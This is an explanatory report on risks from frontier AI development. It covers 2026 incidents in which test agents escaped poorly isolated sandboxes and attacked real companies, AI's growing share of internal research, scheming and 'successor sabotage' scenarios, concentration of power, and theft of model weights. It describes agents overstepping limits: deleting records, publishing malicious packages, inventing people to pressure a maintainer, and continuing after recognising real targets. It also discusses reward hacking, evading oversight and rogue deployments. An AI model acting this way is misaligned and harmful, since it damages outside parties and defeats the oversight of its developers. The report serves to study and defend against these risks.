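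Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

All four incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular, an outside security company, had built for Anthropic. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

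| Model | What it did | What it did when the target appeared real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued, in all four runs |
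| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The package Mythos 5 published was public for about an hour. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 obtained credentials from that system and used them to get into one of the company's databases. It had not chosen this company as a target, and the company had no connection with the exercise.

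Anthropic could at first reach only two of the victims of the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. The two companies might never have found out if Anthropic had not searched its own records. Hugging Face did notice, but it couldn't identify the attacker without OpenAI's help. Three victims are too few to estimate how much of this harm is missing from public records, but these cases confirm that outsiders can be harmed without knowing it.

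### The UK AI Security Institute, Meta and Google

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

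AISI had given the agents internet access to let them download tools, so no model escaped from a sandbox. The case also fits the definition of development risk less well than the others, because Anthropic had put Mythos 5 into limited release in June. But the harm would still have come from a test, and AISI had switched off filters that ordinary users cannot remove.

Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, the same contractor Anthropic had used (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person familiar with the matter who said it had changed the victim's internal systems. Irregular said in a statement that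 rapidly advancing models need more carefully controlled test environments (quoted in Piracy Monitor, *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*).

Google confirmed a similar case. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outside party.

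### How much damage the tests did

The known damage was small compared with the catastrophes people fear from advanced AI. It consisted of stolen data and credentials, deleted records, unauthorised changes to systems and cleanup work. None of the organisations reported that anyone had been hurt. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products, and AISI investigated and found no resulting harm outside its tests. The most serious effect Anthropic reported in July was access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

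Hugging Face reported the attack to the police, but *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the immediate consequences as limited. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

Booth adds that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. How likely that is depends on how agents end up at their targets. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because they expected to find material about their test there, and a hospital would have had no such material. But in the Anthropic cases, one company became a victim because of its name, another because it scanned software packages, and a third because it was among about 9,000 targets that a model scanned. A hospital could become a victim in any of these ways. AISI also warns that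 the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its cases, because careful people, rather than technical barriers, stopped the agents.

### What failed

OpenAI's sandbox was connected to a package service so that agents could install the extra software many tasks need without having open access to the internet. But the service could reach the internet, and large numbers of agents shared it, so anyone who took control of it could get online and use it to exchange messages. AISI made a similar compromise when it allowed internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

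Anthropic and Meta had a simpler problem. The isolation they were relying on did not exist. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open, and neither had checked thoroughly. The model's instructions also included Anthropic's false assumption, which gave the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the test. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the model off the internet.

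OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all found out late. OpenAI started investigating eight days after the main intrusion began, and nearly two months after one of its own teams had seen agents on the internet. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, and its security staff noticed on 28 July. They then ended every run within an hour. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest case.

OpenAI could have known sooner if it had monitored these tests. It already had a system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, and it used this system on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not here. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Safeguards are usually removed because they can change the test result, for example by blocking an attack. That reason does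 not apply to monitoring that only alerts staff, since the result is unaffected unless somebody decides to stop the run. The companies and AISI have all since changed how they test.

After the incident, OpenAI also built a test to measure how much difference its product safeguards would have made. It tracks how often a model taking ExploitGym tries to compromise computers outside its task. The software and standing instructions that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce the rate of such attempts more than 100-fold. OpenAI describes its experiments with the similar set-up of Codex, its coding product, as preliminary.

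For this particular danger, the laboratory version was much riskier per task than the version on sale, contrary to the assumption that a system becomes dangerous on release. A public product carries out vastly more tasks, but few customers set an agent an impossible hacking problem and leave it running for days, which reduces the danger in public use.

A 100-fold reduction may also leave a lot of risk. As an invented example, if one in five agents would attack outside computers when run without the product's instructions, one in 500 would still do so with them. In a test that starts 20,000 agents, that is 40 agents. At OpenAI, one agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours. When agents can share what they find, whether any of them finds a way out matters more than how many misbehave at first.

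### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend). On this account, the models followed the exercise's instructions but wrongly treated everything around them as simulated, so the remedy would be to fix the test environment. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped by itself.

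By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

The main evidence came from rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the original incident with altered information. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also gave separate copies of the model the same computer outputs without the earlier part of the run, and these were much more likely to recognise a real system.

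Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model's earlier decision to stop had seemed encouraging, but the model kept going in most of its reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These percentages are hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

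The reruns make the September reading more convincing for Mythos 5, but they do not refute the July reading's point about prevention. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. The open connection made the incidents possible, and the models' recklessness determined how they used it. AISI's case is informative because the internet access was intentional. Some of the agents that went out of bounds had instructions that wrongly made the task look impossible, but others had what they needed to solve it properly.

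If the cause was a misconfigured connection, it affects only the tests that use that connection, whereas a reckless model would have the same tendency in its later work. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. That assurance is weaker because Anthropic's own checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

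### Whether isolation can be made to work

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She said that OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed, because it had a connection for downloading software. Khlaaf used to audit the safety of high-risk systems, such as those in nuclear power plants. These systems often rely on an "air gap", a physical separation from any outside network. By that standard, the AI companies had not yet seriously tried to contain their systems.

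Others doubt that containment can keep up. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that nobody could patch everything "a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, wants stronger containment and preparation for a time when even the best practices aren't good enough. The researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

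The 2026 incidents support the doubters only in part. They are strong evidence against software sandboxes that depend on a shared service. OpenAI's agents got out through such a service, lost their access when the company repaired it, and got out again within days. But every published case involved a network connection that somebody had provided, so none tested an air gap. A model on a computer with no link to the outside world cannot send commands to Hugging Face, however good it is at finding software flaws.

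An air gap would be expensive, though. The servers running the model, the test machines and any software an agent might need would all have to be inside it, and staff would have to get the results out without a network connection. It would be easiest to justify for a hacking test run with the model's safeguards off, which needs only a fixed set of targets. AISI's exercise is harder to isolate because it gave agents live internet access to match what a capable human attacker could do. Testers who want that much realism have to limit which outside systems the agent can reach, and monitor it while it runs.

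## Unreleased systems at work inside their developers

An air gap can work for a test, but it would defeat the purpose of most internal deployment, which depends on the model's access to the company's code, data and machines. Even if a model in internal use never accesses an outsider's computer, it can affect society through the later models it helps to build and the advantage it gives to the people who control it.

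### How one model helps to build the next

Most progress in AI comes from many small improvements. A researcher thinks of a change, writes code to try it, runs an experiment, checks for errors and, if the change works, adds it to the next main training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents helping throughout this process, although high-level planning is a tiny part of what they do. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked. Before June, their total running time was less than the staff's working time.

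According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

Agents also run experiments. Before each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open research question of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do in about a week of work. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem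 and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Some of the work keeps the company's own computers running and secure. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they take effect. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines, and it found the setting responsible in about two hours. Work like this requires wide permissions. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the actions. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions in a month, though the figure does not show how many would have done any damage.

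Developers use the code and experimental results to build the next model, which staff then use for the same work. Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, call this a self-reinforcing loop. The loop already exists, but people are still part of it. OpenAI's staff choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Over six months of 2026, they also had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and trains its successor without people, remains a forecast.

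### How long developers use models before release

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published two reports on internal deployment. One of them, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, finds that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The public went without it for longer, because the announcement brought only a limited release. OpenAI's six months with GPT-4, mentioned earlier, is the best-known longer case. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

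Developers never release some of their systems. Meta used a code-writing system called TestGen-LLM only on its own platforms, Instagram and Facebook, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is an AI far more capable than people, would presumably keep every system it builds before then to itself.

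These few cases don't establish a trend, but Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more of their best models in-house, because a model that can do the work of scarce AI researchers may be worth more to them doing research than sold as a product. Keeping it private also stops competitors from using it. Some critics argue that withholding release widens the gap between internal and public models. The number of weeks is an incomplete measure of the developer's lead. If research now moves twice as fast as it used to, six weeks of exclusive use allow as much progress as twelve did before.

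### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" is the second-highest level, at which AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. None of the work reached full autonomy.

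AI's contribution may have grown less than the rise from 1% to 26% suggests. More than 90% of the work was at the level of "collaboration" or above, and a task moves from collaboration to leadership when staff stop directing it along the way. Many tasks could have crossed that line within a few months without a similar jump in AI's contribution. Claude models also rated the work of Claude models, so a consistent bias in their judgement could affect the whole estimate.

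OpenAI measures how often agents succeed. In November it published a follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results:

| Research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% completed without human help | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

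Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to judge, leaving those tasks out overstates the success rate. The task lengths are also estimates of how long a person would take.

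The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not of all OpenAI's research. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder work, which would hold the success rate down even while the agents' contribution grows. Both companies' figures cover AI agents in general, so they do not isolate the contribution of unreleased models. Better evidence on that comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers in March 2026, when Mythos Preview was available only inside the company. The median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with it as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

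### Faster progress than outsiders can prepare for

Internal deployment could harm society by speeding up AI research so much that governments, companies and the public have too little time to prepare for new abilities. Stix and colleagues illustrate the idea with a calculation about algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They write efficiency after *t* years as

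E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ

where E₀ is the efficiency at the start and k is the yearly improvement. They take k to be 3 at the 2025 pace, which means that after a year a developer needs only a third of the computing power for the same result. They then suppose that an internal model raises k to 9. To find how long the company now needs for a year's worth of the old progress, they solve 9ᵗ = 3, which gives t = ½, or six months.

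Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but since 9 is 3 squared, progress is only twice as fast. Tripling the rate would require k = 27 and would fit a year's progress into four months. The example also keeps k fixed at 9, whereas in the scenario that worries them, each new model raises k again.

In November 2026, METR published evidence of a speed-up close to the one in this example. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain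 the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

Other estimates exist. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced would imply for their research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's own judgement from August. The estimates measure different things:

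| Source | Estimated speed-up | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, July | More than 2 times | Output per researcher | Assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old; colleagues at METR disagree |
| Anthropic, August, in Benzinga | Significant, but under 2 times | Research speed compared with having no AI | The company is judging itself |
| METR, November | About 2 times | How fast models improve on tests | Ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests |

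METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The estimate also relies mostly on tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative. The August and November estimates are easier to reconcile than they look. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8, which is less than a doubling.

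A further speed-up is less certain, because the jobs that AI does badly will take up more of everyone's time. If agents did three-quarters of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most four times as fast. If the human share fell to a tenth, the limit would rise to ten times, so automating the last few human tasks would make a large difference. OpenAI adds that a shortage of computing power may hold research back. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

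Outsiders have trouble seeing the speed-up. Mowshowitz argues that someone with data only on public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include unreleased models, so governments that plan around public products could be relying on outdated information.

Serious harm from this is still a forecast. Mythos Preview is a mild example of the problem. For at least six weeks, Anthropic had a model that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems, while most of the people responsible for those systems didn't know it existed. No known attack resulted, but a longer delay or a less careful company would have left the systems more exposed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic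 risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Flaws that pass into released models

An internal model can also introduce a flaw into a later model that the public will use. This can easily happen through two of the privileged tasks described earlier, generating training data and evaluating other models. If the internal model writes training examples that contain a subtle error, the next model may learn the error. If it writes a faulty test, the developer may miss a fault in the next model. Keeping the internal model in the laboratory does not prevent this harm, because the flaw is in the model that the developer releases.

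Developers have always made mistakes of this kind without bad intentions, and AI catches some of them. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public Claude website. But a model that writes code and a copy that checks it may share blind spots. People could look for what both miss, though Anthropic expects human review to slow development if agents write code faster than people can read it.

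A more serious possibility is that the internal model causes the flaw deliberately. Stix and colleagues are mainly concerned with "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. They imagine a model given the broad task of improving AI research. At first it does so well that the developers give it more computing power and freedom. Then ethics reviews, legal checks and attempts to change its goal slow its work. Whenever it finds a way around one of these, its research goes better, and training rewards the behaviour. Avoiding oversight gradually becomes a habit, and the model may hide copies of itself, sabotage safety research or alter the training of its successor to protect its own goals.

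Acharya and Delaney call the last of these "successor sabotage" in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, the other IAPS report, and they too expect it from future models. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic raises a related worry that, as models build their own successors, rare misalignment could accumulate, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

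OpenAI has already seen the first part of this scenario, in which training sometimes rewarded the research model described earlier for getting around a task's intended rules. The later steps, in which a model forms lasting secret goals and passes them on, remain hypothetical. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

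The sabotage forecast depends on whether a model could keep up its deception through every check between its own work and its successor's release. A bad training example has to survive data cleaning, have a noticeable effect among billions of others, and produce a fault that release tests miss. Sabotage would probably be difficult for a model that controls only one of these stages. It would be much easier for a model that also cleans the data and writes the tests, so the risk grows as developers hand more of the process to the same system.

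### Power in the hands of a few people

A model that only its developer can use gives that developer an advantage. Stix and colleagues think this could concentrate power without outsiders noticing or restraining it. If a company improves its models mainly through better software, it doesn't need to build new data centres, which have been one of the few outward signs of progress. It could then have the equivalent of a huge workforce that costs little, works around the clock and cannot strike. It could outcompete ordinary businesses in many industries before regulators understood what was happening.

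The advantage may belong to only part of the company. A developer can give all its staff access to an internal model, or limit access to certain teams or a few executives. Wide access gives more people an opportunity to misuse or leak the model, but it also means that more people know what the company has and can object to how their colleagues use it. If only the chief executive and a few trusted researchers have access, fewer people can steal the model, but almost no one else can see how it is used.

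Someone who can change a model's standing instructions can change whose interests it serves. Stix and colleagues cite reports, apparently confirmed by an xAI engineer, that Grok 3 was at one point instructed to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok was a public product, so users could notice that something was wrong, but with an internal model, the only people able to notice might be those who wrote the instructions.

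The most extreme case Stix and colleagues describe is a coup. Someone who wants to seize a government by force normally needs many helpers, any of whom might refuse or warn the authorities. A model that could do the planning, hacking and propaganda would reduce the number of helpers needed. They also describe a slower version in which nobody plans to take power, but a company gains influence over a government that has come to depend on its AI for important decisions.

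So far, only the unequal access has materialised. Among OpenAI's researchers, the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports spending of up to $23,000 a day by November. Few outside organisations could afford this for a single employee. But the researchers are using the AI for research, and neither Apollo Research nor IAPS reports a case of someone using an internal model to gain political power. Maheshwari and colleagues nevertheless treat insiders as a separate source of risk, and recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Several laws now require such reports.

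### Whether slow institutions protect society

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that society adopts AI slowly suggests an objection to all three forecasts. Even if a laboratory doubles the speed of its research, hospitals, courts and banks will still need years to buy the resulting products, change their procedures and retrain their staff. Until then, a better model in the laboratory changes little outside it. Faster research might lead to a tool being invented a year sooner but widely used only a few months sooner.

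Most economic effects of AI do seem to depend on its adoption, which is slow. Anthropic writes that today's models are at an early stage of spreading through the economy, though it expects major changes even if models stop improving. Slow adoption also gives people time to discover an inherited flaw before they rely on the model for anything important. That protection is weaker for organisations that already use a developer's models through an online service. They can often switch to the newest model by changing a setting, so a flaw could reach them on the day of release.

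Slow institutions make defense harder. In the first weeks of its limited release, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, and Anthropic said the main difficulty then became fixing them fast enough. An attacker with a similar model could use a flaw as soon as the model found it, while a hospital would have to wait for the software's maker to write a fix, then test and install it on machines its doctors are using. The faster research produces models with this ability, the less time the hospital has.

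The objection applies to some ways of gaining power but not to others. A government cannot become dependent on a company's AI without first adopting it, which usually takes years and leaves a public record of contracts and budgets. A small group using a model for hacking or propaganda would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. To hold power, though, the group would still need soldiers, officials and judges to obey. How a model would secure their obedience is the least developed part of Stix and colleagues' scenario.

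## Stolen copies and published results

A developer that keeps its best model for internal use has an advantage only while nobody else has a copy. Someone may steal or leak the weights. The model's results, such as a proof or a list of software flaws, may also leave the laboratory, usually because the developer wants them to. Both can happen without the developer releasing the model or the model getting itself onto an outside computer.

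### Why nobody can recall a copy

A model's weights are numbers in a file, so copying them is quick. At two bytes each, 65 billion weights fill 130 gigabytes, which takes about 17 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. A trillion weights would take about four and a half hours. The thief doesn't pay for training, and the original file stays in place, so nothing looks missing.

A stolen copy works as well as the original but has fewer safeguards, because filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which costs far less than the original training. The developer can't suspend the copy the way Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can correct only its own version.

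Meta lost control of a model in this way in 2023. LLaMA was a family of language models, the largest of which had 65 billion weights. In late February, Meta offered the files to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but people were already sharing them through BitTorrent, which passes pieces of a file between users' computers and so has no central copy to delete. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

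The leak is good evidence that a copy is permanent, but it provides little evidence that the copy is dangerous. No disaster followed, and Meta released the next version as a public download in July 2023. Those models were far weaker than current ones such as Mythos Preview.

### RAND's security levels

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers each should stop.

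| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate upper limit of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
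| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable agencies | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 ways to attack. Irregular is the contractor that built the hacking exercises in the Anthropic and Meta incidents, and its chief executive was one of the report's authors. Many of the attacks don't involve clever software. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, compromising a supplier and armed break-ins.

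A developer could protect a model it never ran by encrypting the file and disconnecting the computer that held it. This is impossible for a model deployed internally, because the weights have to be on many machines, in a form the machines can compute with, and staff need a connection to them all day. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops.

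Developers can still slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves those machines. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabits per second, sending out a trillion weights would take more than 18 days, which would give security staff time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Nevo argues that market forces alone won't secure the weights, and this seems right. A developer that loses its model loses a trade secret, but if the thief uses it to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for the highest security level, came only in 2026, two years after RAND described that level.

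RAND's limits on the size of an attack are also based on people doing the work. A small group with good AI agents may now be able to do what used to take ten people several months, so a developer's defences could stop fewer attackers than they did in 2024, even if they haven't changed.

### The October intrusion at Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. It was working under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models.

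Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said that its source code, model weights and customers' conversations were safe. According to Anthropic's account in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. It then reached data that included some customers' business contact details and basic account records. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

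Both companies have something to gain from their version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, and Anthropic wants customers to trust it. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and didn't disclose everything it had done, while Cathedral says it kept its access to the minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft report for the Washington Post, thought Cathedral had found serious problems and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. He is not an obvious critic of Anthropic, having organised an open letter in June asking the government to lift its restrictions on the company's models.

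*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who reasoned that if such a young company could do this, China might not be far behind. That worry is fair for office software but weaker for model weights, since the attackers failed against Anthropic's own software and nothing published suggests they got close to the machines holding a model. Office systems could still help a thief who is after the weights, because they show who has access, what those people earn and which suppliers they use.

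### Know-how is harder to lock up

The staff messages were valuable in themselves. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better, and identifies 44 ways of stealing them. A developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, experiments and employees' memories. An outsider can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. In October the authorities arrested a man accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty.

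Simple mistakes also let information out. In late March 2026, human error at Anthropic exposed documents about Mythos, and the company had to confirm that the model existed. Five days later, according to the technology consultancy Digital Applied, Anthropic mistakenly published an internal debugging file with an update to its coding tool, Claude Code. The file contained no model weights, but anyone could use it to reconstruct the tool's roughly 512,000 lines of source code. Within hours, people had copied the code across the internet.

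Someone who steals know-how still has to train a model, which takes time, money and chips. But the developer may never find out about the theft, because it can't tell from a rival's new model where the ideas came from. A state that trained a model with stolen know-how would also have little reason to release it. Anthropic argues in a statement on models with downloadable weights that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for China's army alone.

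### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group in a private chat channel on Discord gained access to the model the same day by guessing its web address.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the address from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Two weeks later the group was reportedly still using the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* says that the group avoided hacking partly to escape notice.

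Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no sign that its own systems were affected. When VKTR, a news site about AI at work, covered the case, Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had ended the access.

These people could use the model but did not have a copy of it. Anthropic could lock them out once it knew who they were, and until then it could in principle see what they asked. The group's intentions seem to explain the lack of known harm, because nothing in these accounts suggests that any barrier would have stopped a member from trying to attack someone.

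The case is also only partly one of development risk, since limited release had begun that day. A person connected with the group told Bloomberg that the group could also reach other unreleased models. If that is true, outsiders were using systems that Anthropic had not offered to anyone, but the claim comes from one anonymous source. Worries about Chinese access to Mythos contributed to the US government's action against Anthropic in June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

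### How the number of holders changes the risk

The more organisations hold a copy of the weights, the more likely it is that one of them loses it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each holder has a 2% chance of losing its copy in a given year, and that what happens to one holder has no bearing on the others. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

This is 2% for one holder and 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, for forty. To bring the total for forty back to 2%, each holder would have to cut its risk to about 1 in 2,000.

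The 55% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all forty holders rely on one supplier and can lose a copy only through that supplier, either all of them lose it or none does, and the chance of a leak is 2%. Shared suppliers therefore make the 55% too high, as long as each holder's own risk stays at 2%. At the other extreme, if no two holders ever lost a copy in the same year, the chance would be 80%.

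The risk of theft probably wouldn't be the same for every holder, or stay constant as the number of holders grew. Attackers will put more effort into breaching a supplier that serves forty holders than one that serves a single holder. One breach can also make the next easier, as the Mercor data did. Some holders will also be less secure than others. If thirty-nine had a risk of 0.1% and one had a risk of 20%, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%, nearly all of it from the weakest holder. A thief who needs only one copy will look for that holder.

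The 55% does not apply to the forty or so companies that received Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave them credits for using the model, which suggests that they ran it as a service and never had the file. Giving them access added about forty sets of logins that could be stolen, but Anthropic can cancel a stolen login.

Releasing a model as a public service can give millions of people access to it without giving anyone else a copy of the weights, which can stay on the same guarded machines. Withholding that kind of release therefore does little to prevent theft. Limiting who stores the weights does much more, whether or not the public can use the model.

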